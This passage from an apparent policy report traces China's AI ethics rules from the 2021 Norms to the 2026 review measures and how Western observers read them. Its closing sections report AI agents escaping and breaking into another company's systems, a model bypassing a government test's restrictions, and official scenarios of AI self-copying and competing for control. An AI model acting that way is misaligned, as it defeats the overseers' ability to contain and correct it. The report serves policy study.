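The company applies to its provincial government or, if it is a central state-owned enterprise, to the responsible ministry. The experts have another 30 days. After approval, the committee must check the project at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for other projects, and can suspend or end it.

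All three categories were already on the 2023 list. They depend on what a system does and where people use it, not on how capable the underlying model is, so a developer training a very powerful general-purpose model would need outside review only if the project fell into one of these categories.

Article 26 also waives the expert review for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services that already need registration or approval, provided that those procedures take ethics into account. The official explanation from the industry ministry's science and technology department, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Many of the consumer services that influence public opinion must already file with the CAC, so the exemption could remove much of the second category from outside review, although the company's own committee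 would still have to examine them.

The measures create no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so a company that skips a review can be punished only if one of those laws provides for it. The most direct sanction is the committee's power to stop a project, but most committees belong to the organisation that wants the project to succeed.

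### What survives of the 2021 wording

The 2026 measures do not cite the Norms among their legal bases, but much of the language is the same or similar.

| Subject | Ethical Norms (2021) | Ethics review measures (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Fairness, justice, harmony and safety | The same four, plus responsible innovation |
| Human control | People can refuse, leave or halt AI, which stays under human control | Users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation |
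| Robustness | Better resistance to interference | Ability to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference |
| Traceability | Developers should gradually achieve it | Logs must record data, algorithms, models and systems |
| Emergencies | Suppliers should monitor systems and prepare for failures | Committees check for monitoring and emergency plans |
| Fairness | Avoid bias and discrimination | Also prevent "algorithmic exploitation" |

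The phrase "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) appears in both documents, but its meaning has changed. Before work goes ahead, a committee must now ask whether users can intervene in the system, which the Norms never required. However, the list of review questions does not include whether people can refuse the system or withdraw from it.

### How ethics committees work in practice

The best figures come from *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* by Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026). They surveyed 313 universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies by questionnaire between May and July 2024, several months after the 2023 measures took effect.

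All 53 medical institutions had an ethics committee, as did 87 percent of universities and 78 percent of research institutes. Only 17 of the 89 companies (19 percent) had one, and 13 of those 17 committees had fewer than the required seven members. More than 30 percent of the companies had never held any training in science ethics. During field visits, some organisations told the researchers that they lacked qualified reviewers, that standards varied and that procedures were not transparent.

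These figures provide little direct evidence about AI companies, because the researchers sent the questionnaire to organisations that had received state funding for biomedical and health research. Large technology companies may have better committees, but medicine has a much longer tradition of ethics review than software, so the weak results for companies are not encouraging. The organisations also assessed themselves, which probably inflated the results. The researchers did not report how often a committee had rejected or changed a project, which would be the most useful thing to know.

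Zhao Jingwu (2025), a legal scholar at Beihang University, similarly found in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that ethics reviews in China were often a formality or existed only on paper. Zhao blamed this on confusion about the reviews' purpose, which left their scope, standards and procedures vague. Zhao proposed making review committees compulsory only for sensitive research, and using their findings together with security assessments to decide what further controls a project needs.

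The government is still working out how to conduct these reviews. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched trials in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua cited algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as examples of the risks that made the reviews necessary.

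## What did Western researchers think these documents meant for AI safety?

In 2021 most Western specialists read the two documents as Chinese technology policy, alongside the new data laws and the campaign against the platforms. Few asked what they meant for AI safety in the narrower sense of whether people can stay in control of AI systems far more capable than those of the time.

### CSET's translations

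CSET mainly helped by making the documents readable in English. In September 2021, its newsletter covered the draft recommendation rules between items on the two data laws, and highlighted the right to see and edit user tags. In October, CSET published a translation of the Ethical Norms with a short introduction that covered human control over AI alongside personal information and monopolies, but not advanced AI.

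The same newsletter presented a translation of the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which touches on advanced AI more directly. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, wrote it with JD Explore Academy, JD.com's research laboratory. According to CSET's summary, the white paper recommends a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It also recommends more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and wider use of federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place.

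The white paper is mostly about more ordinary problems, and its preface lists stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues. Sheehan analysed it for the think tank MacroPolo, where he then worked, in *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). He found the white paper's definition of trustworthy AI close to the OECD's and almost identical to one from the consulting firm Deloitte. He was most hopeful about testing, because CAICT had already invited companies to submit products for evaluation in April 2021. Shared benchmarks had sped up progress in image recognition, and he thought benchmarks for robustness or explainability could do the same.

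The advice on AGI was unusual for a Chinese policy paper linked to a ministry. But it came from a think tank and a company laboratory, and neither document issued over the next two months took it up.

CSET continued to translate Chinese documents on AI. Its *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers* (2023) lists seven papers on the Chinese AI industry. The one on trustworthy AI appeared in English after 47 days, while a 2018 paper on standards took more than two years. CSET later translated a draft of the AI ethics review measures that China adopted in 2026, under the title *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

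### Recommendation algorithms as neglected AI

Toner had doubts about several articles of the draft rules, but credited China with breaking new ground by regulating recommendation algorithms. Toner said these were among the most widespread kinds of AI and among the least discussed in policy circles. If parts of the CAC's approach worked, Toner expected other governments to adopt them.

This relates to AI safety, although Toner did not present it as a safety argument. A video app that maximises viewing time in ways that harm its users is a small, everyday example of a system optimising for a measurable target that differs from what people want.

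According to Sheehan, recommendation algorithms were still a minor subject in international debates on AI governance two years later. He took this as a sign that China had not chosen to regulate them in order to lead the world. Chinese policy advisers had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it was moving too slowly. It is also unclear whether the rules worked well enough to be worth copying, because so much of the evidence comes from the CAC itself.

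An initial search found no analysis of either document by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about how AI treaties might fail, credits GovAI with work on Beijing's strategic priorities. It points to Sheehan, Jeffrey Ding and Concordia AI, among others, for research on China's domestic rules, and notes that this research rarely connects with treaty design.

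### The debate on LessWrong

Some readers asked about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. They wrote on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss it. In the 2021 post *Chinese government's guidelines on AI*, a user called RomanS argued that a surprisingly large part of the Ethical Norms related to existential risk, although the Norms never mention it directly. RomanS quoted the passages on human control, the right to suspend an AI system, monitoring of potential risks, self-restraint in research and transparent algorithms.

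The Norms include several provisions that people worried about existential risk also want, but there is little sign in the text that the committee had that risk in mind. These provisions would help people control a very capable system, but they apply equally to a faulty chatbot. The committee's announcement, in CSET's translation, lists the public concerns it considered: "privacy, bias, discrimination, fairness, and so on". Article 1 has a similar list. One of RomanS's quotations also contains the mistranslation "self-censorship".

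The wider Chinese debate makes RomanS's reading somewhat more plausible. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, reviewed 262 articles on AI ethics from leading Chinese journals, nearly all published in 2019 and 2020. Threats to human agency were the third most common concern (88 references), after privacy (99) and equality (95). This concern included what would happen if AI reached a "singularity", the point at which it outgrows human intelligence. A committee that included prominent academics would probably have known of this discussion.

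RomanS also believed that the Norms regulated AI research by almost anyone in China. The evidence given in one comment was that they took effect at once and had no official English translation, which suggested that the government meant them for internal use. Neither point shows that the Norms were binding. The translation in AGORA is unofficial, but an AI ethics institute had put it online by 27 September, two days after the committee published the Norms.

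#### Were the Norms hollow?

One commenter called the Norms hollow, no better than telling people to do good things and avoid bad ones. Another said that anyone who had read Chinese bureaucratic prose would recognise the style, and that a government even slightly concerned about a problem would behave differently. A third said that in a serious attempt, officials might review AI research, freeze dangerous publications and, if necessary, make them state secrets.

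A defender of the Norms admitted that they could have been much better but considered them the least hollow government policy on existential risk so far. The defender ranked Britain's National AI Strategy second. That strategy explicitly mentioned the long-term risk of AGI whose goals do not match human ones, but its proposed actions were even vaguer.

The critics' word "hollow" is a fair description of most of the Norms, but it fits the practical articles for suppliers less well. The critics also could not have known that similar wording would reappear in the 2026 ethics review measures.

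#### Yi Zeng and the question of sincerity

Others thought the committee was sincere but had written the Norms too vaguely for anyone to enforce them uniformly across a large industry. They believed in its sincerity partly because they had met Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One commenter believed Zeng was on the committee and perhaps chaired it. Another had spoken with Zeng for about two hours in total and was impressed by Zeng's concern and influence.

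SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile from a Singapore government conference on AI, confirms that Zeng belongs to the committee and lists Zeng as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. But Zhu says the chair was Xue Lan, a scholar of science policy. Zhu describes Zeng as the leading author of the earlier *Beijing AI Principles* and as one of the scholars whose concerns shaped official guidelines.

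Zeng's own views differ from the Norms, which are explicitly people-centred, although they also call for harmony between humans and machines. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng called human-centred AI principles "somewhat short-sighted", partly because future AI might become self-conscious or a moral agent. Zeng's sincerity is therefore weak evidence of what the committee as a whole intended.

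#### Does vagueness protect a company?

One commenter replied that vague rules matter more in China than in the United States. The commenter said little would happen to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, if he broke a vague American rule, but Jack Ma of Alibaba would be in trouble if he broke one that the Chinese government cared about.

The cancelled listing of Ant Group shows that the state has this kind of power. But Sheehan cites it as an example of Xi Jinping's personal intervention, and found no similar involvement in the AI rules. A company has reason to fear a vague norm only if it expects someone powerful to take an interest. Even then, a company that fears the leadership learns to avoid giving offence, which may have little to do with making its systems controllable.

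### Sheehan's case for taking the rules seriously

Other Western observers argued instead that the Party's unchecked power makes the rules meaningless, because the leadership can ignore them. Sheehan also saw why people might dismiss the rules as cover for mass surveillance, but he argued that they change what Chinese companies build and that those changes spread abroad through Chinese products. Foreign governments could also learn from the methods without sharing the aims, since a duty to disclose how an algorithm works can serve censorship or democratic oversight.

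#### Rules as practice for regulators

Sheehan argued in July 2023 that China was learning to regulate AI by writing one narrow rule after another. In his view, officials were learning about the technology and the companies while building tools they could reuse, which is why he called the algorithm registry "regulatory scaffolding".

Later events support his view of the registry. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC issued rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. These rules required providers to file with the registry. The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI used the registry again, and in November 2026 the CAC merged the filings for all these technologies into one system.

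The same period also shows the limits of narrow rules. Within months of ChatGPT's release, the CAC decided that its new deep synthesis rules were not enough. The rules relied heavily on labels, which suit fake videos better than text, and covered only services provided over the internet. Sheehan thought China was deliberately issuing rules and then patching them, and that this would probably lead to a comprehensive AI law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing one that year. Three years later, China still had no such law. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

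It is harder to tell whether officials have become more expert, because no outside assessment shows how much they have improved since their first meetings with companies. The registry was also designed around individual algorithms, and some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. That works for an app with separate systems for filtering and recommending, but it is awkward for a general-purpose model that does thousands of different tasks.

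#### Explanations and interpretability

Sheehan's other argument has more to do with AI safety because it concerns interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability to detect dangerous behaviour. In January 2022 Sheehan wrote that if regulators put the duty to explain algorithms into practice, it "could spur" Chinese companies to experiment with new interpretability methods. He thought CAICT's certificates might also help, or might become a way for officials to extract money from companies.

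There is little evidence that the duty had this effect. Weibo's public formula for its trending list, for instance, required no new research. The final rules also did not define what counted as an adequate explanation. Companies may have told the CAC more in confidence.

### From human control to loss of control

The Norms demanded in 2021 that AI always stay under human control, but they did not describe how people might lose it. The description came later, and from the CAC, whose recommendation rules had been mainly about public opinion. The Straits Times traces how the official language developed:

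- **September 2024:** A safety framework produced under the CAC's guidance included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.
- **September 2025:** An expanded version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle.
- **May 2026:** The CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.
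- **July 2026:** Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the 2025 principle to threats to human survival. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a newer framework, which existed by October 2026, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

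The guidelines for agents are closer to practical safety work than anything in the Norms, because they cover what a developer does when a system misbehaves. But China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer Anthropic has advocated. Some official warnings about powerful AI also concern foreign rivals. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

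#### The *Qiushi* essay

The bluntest warning came from Qing Yuan (2026) in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The essay said that the most advanced AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage containing this warning as a separate article on 27 November, so the wording was probably not an oversight.

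The essay does not name the models, but there had been recent examples from both countries. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a British government test, as The Straits Times reported.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of progress.

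The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that also covers deepfakes, autonomous weapons, poorer countries' lack of computing power and foreign export controls. Qing Yuan calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and repeats the Norms' demand for human control in the same Chinese words (始终处于人类控制之下). But the essay does not propose slowing AI development. It recommends that countries cooperate first on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would leave the danger to human survival for later.

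Chinese companies are not treating advanced AI as cautiously as CAICT and JD's laboratory advised in 2021. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "a very plain idea".
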